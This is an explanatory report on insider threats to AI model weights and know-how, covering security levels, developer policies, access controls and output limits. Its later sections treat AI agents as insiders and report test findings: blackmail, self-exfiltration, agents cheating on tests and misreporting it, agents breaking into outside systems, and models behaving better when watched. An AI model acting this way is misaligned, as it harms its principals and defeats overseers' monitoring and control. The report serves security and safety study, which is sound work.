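- Researchers use functions that the security team has checked. They might send text to the model and get text back, or fine-tune the model (train it further) through functions that never return the weights.
- Researchers run any code they like on a protected server, but the server limits how much data can come out.
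- Researchers work freely on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

Checking the functions is difficult because a function can leak the weights without copying the file. If it returns one weight at a time, a researcher can call it repeatedly until they have them all. An engineer can also extract weights through a function that lets them choose how to score the model's errors.

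RAND would cap the second kind of access at 100 people and the third at 50. Only 20 people could make copies of the weights. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each full copy, such as one made to set up a new data center.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended this approach to AI know-how, with 44 attack vectors and a separate set of five levels. Insider threat programs start at the third level there too, but restricted interfaces help much less, because an output limit can't stop a researcher from describing a technique in conversation. The main control is instead compartmentalization, dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. This affects much more of everyday work than protecting a file does. A developer might therefore choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how, although someone who steals the weights may also learn some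 of the techniques behind them.

### The insiders Anthropic's standard leaves out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Its ASL-3 security standard at first explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. In May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

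The 2025 policy counted any insider as "sophisticated" if they had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access, so the term had little to do with skill. It included the engineers who run the models every day. The insiders left in scope had no such access. They would have to get past some barrier first, which makes them more like outside attackers.

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, includes a promise to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections. It doesn't give a new list of the insiders those protections should stop, so the minimum presumably still has the 2025 exclusion.

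Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. First, its worry about chemical, biological and similar weapons was that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards on almost any subject, than through theft. The few employees who could steal a model would not change the risk much. Second, its concerns about AI automating AI research mostly did not depend on stolen weights.

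The argument about weapons works reasonably well for an employee who would use the stolen model alone. It is weaker for one who publishes the weights, because a single theft could then give a model without safeguards to anyone with the hardware to run it. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The exclusion is easier to defend if universal jailbreaks are much more likely than theft followed by publication, but the policy's explanation includes no estimate of either.

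Employees covered by the exclusion may still face controls. Anthropic (2026) still lists on its website the non-binding security plans it announced in October 2024, and says many of the measures were already in place then. Under the plans, employees would get temporary access to the weights only after giving a reason, using a hardware key and getting a colleague's approval. Researchers would have tools that don't expose the weights, and fake weights would serve as bait. These measures would restrict people with valid access. The company may well be using many of them, but it doesn't promise in its standard that they would stop such people.

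The same policy recommends far more for the industry as a whole. Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate AI research, a developer should have to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not do much to cause a catastrophe. The controls would apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Security against weight theft would have to be roughly at RAND's level 4. Anthropic says it can't commit to all this alone, because a developer that paused to meet the standard might fall behind less careful ones. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic does plan to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including worrying behavior by insiders.

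### Other developers and the law

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that all of the policies except that of the South Korean company Naver cover the security of model weights. But a policy can cover weight security without specifying how many employees may access the weights, so this finding shows little about insiders.

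OpenAI's policy, as quoted by METR, requires security controls for highly capable models while they are still in development. This matters because engineers handle the weights a great deal during training. Meta's 2025 framework would limit access to a small number of experts once a model reached the framework's highest risk category, which resembles RAND's cap but doesn't specify how many people could have access.

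California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer or modification by "internal or external parties". The law leaves the choice of controls to the developer. It doesn't limit how many people may have access or require a particular security level, so a developer with modest controls could comply by describing them honestly and following them.

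Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must set a security goal that states which attackers they intend to stop, and the code also lists insider threats among these attackers. A developer that derived its controls only from an outsider's kill chain would therefore have to explain a gap under either text.

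### Starting from access instead of stages

Neither the law nor RAND provides a procedure that takes a developer from its own staff list to a list of controls. A security team could assemble one from RAND's measures and the failures in earlier cases:

1. List every role and path that reaches the weights, including people who can't open the file but can change who does.
2. For each role, write down the permitted actions that could lead to a loss, alone or in combination.
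3. Ask whether the job needs each action. If it doesn't, remove the permission. If it does, choose a control that still works when the person, the password and the laptop are all genuine.
4. Give testers an employee's access and ask them to steal the weights.

The table shows what the first three steps might produce for a typical developer.

| Role | Permitted action that could cause a loss | Control that still restricts them |
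|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | Saving a copy of the half-trained model to a new place | Fixed storage locations, and a second person's approval for new copies |
| Researcher | Running code that reads out the weights a little at a time | Approved functions, or a cap on outgoing data |
| Engineer who maintains those functions | Changing one so that it returns more than it should | Review by a second person, and a delay before the change takes effect |
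| System administrator | Granting themselves access, restoring a backup elsewhere or deleting logs | No approving their own requests; logs on a system that other people run |
| Data center technician | Removing a drive during a repair | Encryption, escorts and searches |
| Customer's staff, where the model runs on the customer's machines | Copying the installed file | Sealed hardware, or a decision not to offer such installations |
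| Executive | Ordering an exception to any of these rules | Approvers who can refuse, and logs the executive can't alter |

Only two or three of these people would appear on a list of "employees with access to the weights". The administrator may never open the file, and the technician may work for a cloud provider, so a policy that defines insiders as the developer's employees could miss the technician. RAND lists "organizationally approved access" among its vectors, but the executive is easy to forget because people rarely think of an order from the top as an attack.

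The second step needs to cover combinations of permissions. An engineer might be allowed to restore backups to a test server, and everyone might be allowed to download files from test servers. Each permission seems harmless by itself, but together they let the engineer download the weights from a backup.

The third step also covers people who leave or change jobs. Permissions that expire unless someone renews them limit the damage if a manager forgets to cancel them. RAND recommends periodic renewal at level 3. On a person's last day, the company should close their accounts, review their recent copying, and replace any shared keys they knew.

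For the last step, RAND recommends at level 3 that outside testers receive employee credentials. At level 4, it recommends that a team start on the server that holds the weights and look for ways out. Such tests skip the break-in, so they measure the defenses an insider would face. A developer learns little about those defenses by testing only whether people without access can break in.

### Fewer people, or two at a time

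Giving fewer people access to the weights reduces the chance that at least one of them is malicious. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 200 people can each take the weights without help, and that each independently has a 0.001 chance of being malicious. The chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. With 20 people, it falls to about 2 percent.

The developer could instead keep all 200 but require two people for every copy. The theft then needs at least two malicious people among the 200:

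1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ − 200 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.017

| Who could take the weights | Chance that enough of them are malicious |
|---|---|
| Any one of 200 people | 18% |
| Any one of 20 people | 2% |
| Any two of 200 people | 1.7% |
| Any two of 20 people | 0.02% |

The two measures give almost the same protection in this example, but they disrupt work in different ways. Cutting the number of people with access from 200 to 20 forces 180 people to find another way to do their work. A two-person rule lets all 200 continue, but each has to wait for a colleague. A developer could use the two-person rule for rare actions, such as copying the whole file, and reduce the number of people who have the kinds of access used all day.

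The 1.7 percent is a maximum under these assumptions, because two malicious employees still have to find each other without approaching someone who would report them. But the assumptions are optimistic, since a malicious employee may recruit an honest colleague or deceive one with a plausible request. If approvers accept half of all bad requests, one malicious person is enough half the time, and the risk from 200 people returns to about 10 percent. Independence can also fail if a government places several people at the same company or a bitter dispute turns a whole team against its employer.

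The 0.001 is a guess, and nobody has good data on how many AI engineers would steal a model. The comparison between 200 people and 20 depends less on that guess, because the risk falls roughly tenfold for any small probability.

### A hundred days, or ten

A limit on outgoing data works even if the thief is alone, trusted and never suspected. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit on the protected server is ten gigabytes a day, copying them out takes 100 days. A team that reviewed the totals weekly would have 14 chances to notice.

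But a thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only four bits per weight. If the original uses 16, the thief needs 250 gigabytes, which takes 25 days at 10 gigabytes a day. Part of a model might also be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. That leaves 100 gigabytes, which takes ten days, so there may be only one weekly review before the thief finishes. A limit this high gives the developer some time to catch the thief but doesn't prevent the theft.

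RAND's own examples are much stricter. One is a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, so a single researcher would need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes. But RAND would allow perhaps 50 accounts with such a quota, and someone who controlled all 50 could take 100 gigabytes in two months.

A developer therefore also needs to limit the total. RAND suggests less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, or less than ten gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. One researcher who used the whole monthly quota would exceed that in less than a year, so the two example limits are inconsistent for a model of this size. The developer should probably set the total first and then divide it among the researchers.

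At level 4, the limit covers every connection to the protected equipment, and RAND suggests 5 percent a year. For a one-terabyte file, that is 50 gigabytes a year, so copying the whole file would take 20 years and copying the useful tenth would take two. But the model's answers to customers also count as outgoing data. At about four bytes per token (a word or part of one), 50 gigabytes is 12.5 billion tokens, and a popular service may need far more. The developer can spread customers over many separate installations, each with its own limit, but then it has more copies of the weights to guard.

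The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about output limits more than about most measures. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different settings in mind. A researcher who needs a few charts a day will hardly notice a limit that would make a public chatbot unusable.

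### The two lists compared

The table compares these controls with the ones a team might take from Lockheed Martin's kill chain. The last column covers an outsider who has stolen the engineer's password.

| Control | Derived from | Engineer using their own account | Outsider using that account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email filters and antivirus | Kill chain | No effect | May prevent the theft of the password |
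| Software patches | Kill chain | Little effect | May prevent the break-in |
| Network intrusion detection | Kill chain | Little effect | May reveal remote-control software |
| Firewall rules | Kill chain | Block some uploads | Block some uploads |
| Audit log | Both | Records the copying, unless the engineer can edit it | Also records logins from odd places |
| Limit on outgoing data | Both | Slows the copying | Slows the copying |
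| Decoy weights | Both | Work only if the engineer can't tell they are fake | More likely to work |
| Fewer people with access | Access | Removes most potential thieves | Leaves fewer accounts worth stealing |
| Restricted interface | Access | Prevents direct copying | Prevents direct copying |
| Second person's approval | Access | Forces the engineer to recruit or deceive someone | Forces the outsider to take over a second account or deceive someone |
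| Exit procedures | Access | End access on departure | Close old accounts before someone steals them |

The three controls on both lists come from the kill chain's last stage, the only one the engineer can't skip. Even there, the kill chain gives less guidance than it seems to. A team could check off "audit log" with a log that the administrator can delete. If the team started from who has access, it would notice that the log should record the administrator too.

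Decoys are the weakest of the three against insiders, because an engineer who works with the real weights has no reason to open a fake copy. RAND includes them at level 3 but notes that many experts consider them ineffective.

The kill-chain list omits restricted interfaces, second approvals and limits on how many people have access. The chain starts with an attacker who has no access, so a team working through it isn't prompted to ask who should have access or how much they should be able to do with it. These three controls also do the most to compensate for the lower chance of detecting someone who skips the early stages.

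### An outsider with an employee's password

The kill-chain controls are still worth having, partly because an outsider can become almost an insider. Conversely, RAND says that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as employees.

Suppose each of the 200 accounts in the earlier example has a 0.001 chance of belonging to a malicious employee and a 0.002 chance of being taken over by an outsider. The chance that someone malicious controls at least one account is then about 45 percent. If email filters, patches and hardware keys cut the outsider's chance per account to 0.0005, the total falls to 26 percent. Improving those controls further cannot bring it below 18 percent, because they don't reduce the chance that an account's rightful owner is malicious. Reducing the number of accounts lowers both risks.

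Stolen accounts also weaken the two-person rule. Two malicious employees have to trust each other, but an outsider who has broken into two laptops only has to send a request from one and approve it from the other, which could happen overnight while both owners are asleep. At level 4, RAND therefore recommends waiting at least 24 hours between a proposed change to the software that guards the weights and its approval, so that others have time to see it. Hardware keys that a person must touch also help, since an outsider who has only the password can't touch them.

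Controls from the early stages of the kill chain can also delay or expose an outsider after the password theft, if the outsider still has to search the network for files the engineer could find immediately.

### Costs to research and trust

Many of the tools researchers use today would break the rules of level 3. RAND says popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, gives its users full access to the weights. Some of that research is meant to make AI safer, so a badly designed restriction could slow safety work as well as product development. The isolated room is the best option for such projects, but it is expensive and hard to expand.

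Approvals also take time. If 50 researchers each make two requests a week and a colleague needs 15 minutes to check each one, reviews take 25 hours a week. Researchers may lose even more time waiting for approval. If the company hurries reviewers, they will start approving requests without looking, and requiring a second person will offer little protection.

RAND expects level 4 to require much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels, including letting the security team veto product decisions. Its experts disagreed most about the level 4 and 5 measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and culture. A company competing closely with others has an obvious reason to side with the experts who think those measures are unnecessary.

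The effect on trust depends on the type of control. RAND's level 3 includes background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights. Level 4 adds occasional integrity tests and some monitoring of employees. Staff may reasonably feel that the company suspects them, and CERT's models suggest that heavy monitoring can cause the resentment it is meant to detect. Output limits and restricted interfaces are less personal because they apply to everyone who uses the system and don't require anyone to judge a colleague's debts or travel plans.

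Trust also has some security value, because employees who resent the security team are less likely to tell it when they notice worrying behavior. RAND cites a US Defense Department report that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behavior or changes in behavior before the arrest.

A developer can postpone some of the disruption by starting with measures that researchers will barely notice. It can delete forgotten copies of the weights, move the rest to a few servers, remove permissions that nobody has used for months and send the logs somewhere that administrators can't reach. RAND treats such centralization as a prerequisite for many other controls, since a careful interface on one copy does little good while another copy sits on an open server. The developer can then build better interfaces and move researchers to them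 before it removes direct access. If it removes access first, researchers under deadline will probably find ways around the rules, and each workaround may create another copy for the security team to find.

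## AI agents as insiders

AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks with software tools, for instance by editing code or searching a company's files. Like employees, they need accounts and permissions to do this. An agent with the right permissions could copy a secret file or wipe a server. Some researchers and companies now call agents insiders.

### Apollo's two-part definition

In June 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, made the case to the US government that misaligned AI is an insider risk. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) starts from an official US definition of insider threat as the threat that an insider will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The paper reduces this definition to two elements: an insider has authorized access to something valuable, and takes actions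 that can do damage, on purpose or not.

The first element is easy to show. The US military's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff build on it may work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data. Other models run on classified networks.

For the second element, Pistillo and colleagues match what models have done, mostly in tests, to categories that the government already uses for people.

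| Behavior | Existing category | Evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly reporting information to others ("whistleblowing") | Leak | Tests by Anthropic and Apollo |
| Blackmail | Leak | Tests by Anthropic |
| Tampering with a task or system | Sabotage, or a "cyber threat" that may be unintentional | Work by Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and METR |
| Copying its own weights out, or replicating itself | Unauthorized disclosure, cyber threat or theft | Apollo's tests and a 2026 study of self-replication |
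| Mistakes | Accidental disclosure, or "spill" | No specific study |

Some of the matches are inexact. The paper defines a leak as a deliberate disclosure of classified information to the media, but a blackmailer threatens to disclose something and may never do it.

The blackmail evidence comes from Anthropic's test of 16 models in fictional companies. According to DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment when AI becomes the insider threat* (2025), the models had harmless business goals, sensitive information and the ability to send emails, and the company then changed direction in a way that conflicted with those goals. All 16 misbehaved in some form, but the scenarios left them no ethical way to reach the goal. Such a test can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often it would happen in an ordinary office. The models also date from mid-2025, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge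 that models may not behave this way in real use.

Incidents since then make the concern less hypothetical. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) lists several, including one in September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian Medicare website without being told to.

Pistillo and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff. The harm may be the same, since a leaked document is equally public whoever leaked it. But a security team also has to spot the leaker before the leak, and many of the warning signs it would look for in a person have no equivalent in a model.

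### Human motives and unintended harm

Calling a model an insider can lead people to assume it has human motives. A manager who hears that a model "blackmailed" an executive may imagine spite or fear and look for signs of them. Martin and Mercer (2025) compare human and AI insiders in detail in *I'm Sorry Dave* and warn that apparent deceit may only be statistical reasoning applied to an ambiguous prompt.

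Human-looking motives are also easy to produce in AI models. Ozer and Nti gave seven models a set of workplace dilemmas. Answering as themselves, the models chose an improper shortcut in 1 of 700 answers. When the researchers told them to assume human impulses such as stress and self-preservation, they did so in 64 of 700 answers and gave excuses much like those criminologists hear from offenders.

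People who class AI agents as insiders usually argue that the definition of an insider threat never required a motive. CERT's definition, in Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022), covers people who use their access "either maliciously or unintentionally" in a way that could harm the organization. A literature review by NPSA, the British government's authority on protective security, found that most definitions of an insider depend on access and don't mention malice. CERT's definition refers to "an individual", but Martin and Mercer argue that their own definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

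This reply works as a matter of definition, but it can mislead a team choosing controls. People who cause harm unintentionally usually do something like send an email to the wrong address. Training helps with that, and if the email bounces, the employee doesn't look for another way to reach the wrong person. An agent pursuing a goal may try a second route when the first fails, as a determined thief would, even if it has no wish to hurt the company. The team should therefore plan for persistence, whatever it thinks about the agent's intentions.

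### Stages an agent skips

An AI agent with credentials for a project skips the same five stages of Lockheed Martin's kill chain as an engineer on that project, because the company has already given both access. Its reconnaissance is hard to distinguish from normal work, since an agent fixing a bug also has to search and read code.

This changes when the target lies outside the access that comes with the job, as with Alfozan and the executive conference room. In July 2026, according to Ozer and Nti, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test reached the public internet and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to raise their test scores. OpenAI had given these agents their starting access, but they were outsiders to Hugging Face, so its ordinary defenses against break-ins applied.

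A model usually can't access its own weights either. The computer running the model needs them, but this doesn't give the model permission to open the file. An agent that answers customers' questions would have to get past a barrier before it could copy its weights out, while an agent that maintains the training servers might not.

Some of the missing stages return if an outsider hijacks the agent. Martin and Mercer describe attackers inserting instructions that make a trusted AI system act against its owner. If the instructions come in an email or a document, the attack again has a delivery stage, where a filter may catch it. Email filters may therefore help protect an engineer's agent, even though they do nothing about a malicious engineer.

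An agent also has fewer ways to take data out of a company than a person does, since software can't carry a printout home or join a competitor with what it remembers. Limits on outgoing network data therefore cover a larger share of an agent's routes than of an employee's.

### Indicators that carry over

MITRE plans for its insider framework to combine psycho-social indicators, which concern a person's mind and relationships, with cyber-physical indicators, which concern what the person does on computers and in buildings. Of these, mainly the computer records apply to AI agents.

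| Indicator or check | Does it apply to an AI agent? |
|---|---|
| Records of file access, uploads and commands | Yes |
| Deleted logs or disguised files | Yes |
| Elevated privileges | Yes, and the company can list them |
| Past violations | Yes, and they count against every copy of the model |
| Change of position | Partly; an agent may keep old permissions after it gets a new task |
| Checks before hiring | Partly, as tests before deployment |
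| Grievance | Doubtful; the nearest equivalent is a conflict between its goal and its instructions |
| Recent resignation or dismissal | Doubtful; the nearest equivalent is the model's coming replacement |
| Money trouble | No |
| Suspicious foreign travel | No |

AI agents leave the same logs as human insiders, but their normal activity is different. Indiscriminate downloading was a sign of theft in MITRE's first experiment, but an agent may read a whole folder in seconds in normal work, so someone would have to repeat the experiment with agents before using that indicator. But an agent usually has a written task. If the task is to repair a login page and the agent opens a file of model weights, the mismatch is clear without any history of the agent's behavior.

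Many agents also write out their reasoning, a record that no employer has for its staff. Ozer and Nti gave coding agents tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so agents could pass every test only by breaking a rule. In 97 percent of the 467 episodes where agents cheated, they had recognized the contradiction in their reasoning, but they explained it clearly in only 30 percent of the final reports.

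It is unclear whether agents have anything like a resignation window. Martin and Mercer saw no obvious parallel to employees who turn malicious just before leaving, and thought a model unlikely to turn hostile just because its owner was about to retire it. Later in 2025, researchers reported blackmail by models facing replacement in a simulated workplace. But when Ozer and Nti threatened coding agents with shutdown, the agents that sometimes cheated did so about as often as they had without the threat. CERT's 30-day finding is based on real departures, and no comparable data exist for models.

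Checks before work begins may matter more for AI agents than for people, because most of the spies in Reidy's cases turned only after they were hired, whereas a model may acquire a harmful tendency in training, before any customer uses it. Testers can run thousands of trials in a day, but they have to observe the model's behavior because its answers about itself are a poor guide. GPT-5.6 chose the honest option in all 200 of Ozer and Nti's dilemmas, then cheated in 103 of 120 coding episodes. Later changes to a model or its instructions can also invalidate a good test result, and Martin and Mercer note that upgrades may get less scrutiny than the first deployment.

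A two-person rule may protect less when two copies of one model replace the two people. Suppose each employee has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to help a theft. If these chances are independent, the chance that both employees in a given pair are willing is one in a million. Now suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of having a flaw that makes it approve thefts. Both copies would have the flaw or neither would, so the risk would stay near one in 1,000. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other, which should help if the models don't share the flaw.

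### Dismissal, prosecution and an auditor

Employees who consider stealing could lose their salary, reputation and freedom. For agents, Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the counterpart of disciplinary measures. Decommissioning an agent stops it from doing further harm, but it isn't clear that the prospect would deter it beforehand. The null result for the shutdown threat suggests it may not.

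Ozer and Nti also tested whether the prospect of getting caught affected the agent. In half of the coding episodes, they told the agent that a human auditor would review every change to its files.

| Model | Cheated without the notice | Cheated with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

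Two Claude models never cheated, with or without the notice. The preregistered pooled effect was not statistically significant after correction, and the researchers treat the results for separate models as exploratory. A company that relies on warnings would at least have to test them on each model it uses. The experiment also used small coding tasks, which are very different from stealing weights.

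Clearer instructions worked better than any threat. When Ozer and Nti told agents that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, and that they should leave the test failing and report the conflict, no agent cheated in any of the 280 episodes. Clarifying the rules would stop few people who steal trade secrets. Instructions don't fully control agents either, since two models had edited the test file in 27 earlier episodes after an explicit order not to.

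Prosecution has no obvious role when the insider is an AI agent. Martin and Mercer write that it is unclear whether an AI system can be held meaningfully accountable, or who should be accountable in its place. Fear of liability may still influence the people who build and deploy agents. This also affects research, because CERT's inclusion rule would keep an agent that acted alone out of its collection.

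### Synthetic insiders in the Matrix

The Insider Threat Matrix now has a separate catalog for AI agents. Above Security (2026) launched the Synthetic Insider Threat Matrix with Forscie on August 27. Its 166 entries cover detecting and preventing incidents such as unauthorized data access, privilege misuse and exfiltration by agents. Proofpoint, another sponsor, already describes the Matrix as covering risks "both human and synthetic".

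Above Security says its researchers mapped every tactic "cleanly" onto techniques in the human catalog. In the same press release, Forscie's James Weston says AI "does not neatly fit into the existing human-centred paradigm". Both could be right if the catalog covers what AI agents do but not why they do it. An unauthorized download is the same infringement whether a person or an agent does it, but the original Matrix's motive heading lists human motives such as resentment after a demotion.

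The catalog also covers "shadow AI", which usually means employees using AI tools that their company hasn't approved. In that case the insider is a person, and the remedy may be to provide an approved tool that works equally well.

The entries draw on what Above Security's own agents observe at its customers, and the company sells investigations that use the new categories. The press release doesn't give the number of cases. As with the original Matrix, a team can use the catalog to describe an incident but not to learn which incidents are common.

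### Reports to regulators and rules for "persons"

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) instead treat insider threats and misbehavior by AI models as separate risks. Their guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, proposes what AI developers should tell regulators about models they use internally. They use "insider threats" only for employees and contractors, but ask about means, motive and opportunity for both risks.

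| | AI model | Employee or contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on capability tests, including tests of covert reasoning | How much the internal model adds to what public models offer |
| Motive | Behavior when the model appears to be unwatched, and past incidents | Vetting, security violations and numbers of people flagged |
| Opportunity | Permissions, monitoring, and tests of the controls | Number of people at each level of access, monitoring, and approval rules |

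The motive row shows an advantage of dealing with models. A developer can put copies of a model in the same tempting situation a thousand times, which would be unethical to do to its staff. The results may understate bad behavior, because models can sometimes recognize a test and behave better during it.

Delaney and colleagues want a report every three months, and within 14 days of a change that undermines the developer's case for safety. They would send the part about employees to regulators as a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could learn from it which controls to expect. In contrast, insider threats in the European Union's code of practice include theft or sabotage "carried out by models".

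US insider threat programs may not cover AI models because of how the rules are worded. In the online version of its paper, Apollo Research points to a 2017 defense law and a Defense Department instruction that refer to "a person", and to contractor rules that define an insider as "personnel". Pistillo and colleagues add that this gap could make models riskier than staff. That doesn't follow from the wording alone, because an agent may face strict technical limits that aren't classed as insider threat controls.

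The paper proposes that agencies test models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitor them continuously and block harmful actions, and keep strengthening controls that hold even if testing and monitoring fail. Agencies would also define which behavior disqualifies a model from access and how to revoke that access. Apollo has an interest in the proposal for adversarial testing because it does such testing, but all of these measures are sensible and none depends on calling the model an insider.

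Classifying AI agents as insiders would mainly determine who is responsible for watching them. An agency that does so has an office with that duty, although the office may know little about AI. It would also need to replace some of its methods rather than adapt them. For example, Pistillo and colleagues suggest borrowing from the guidelines that US agencies use to decide who may see classified information, but those guidelines cover debts, drinking and foreign relatives, which don't apply to AI agents.
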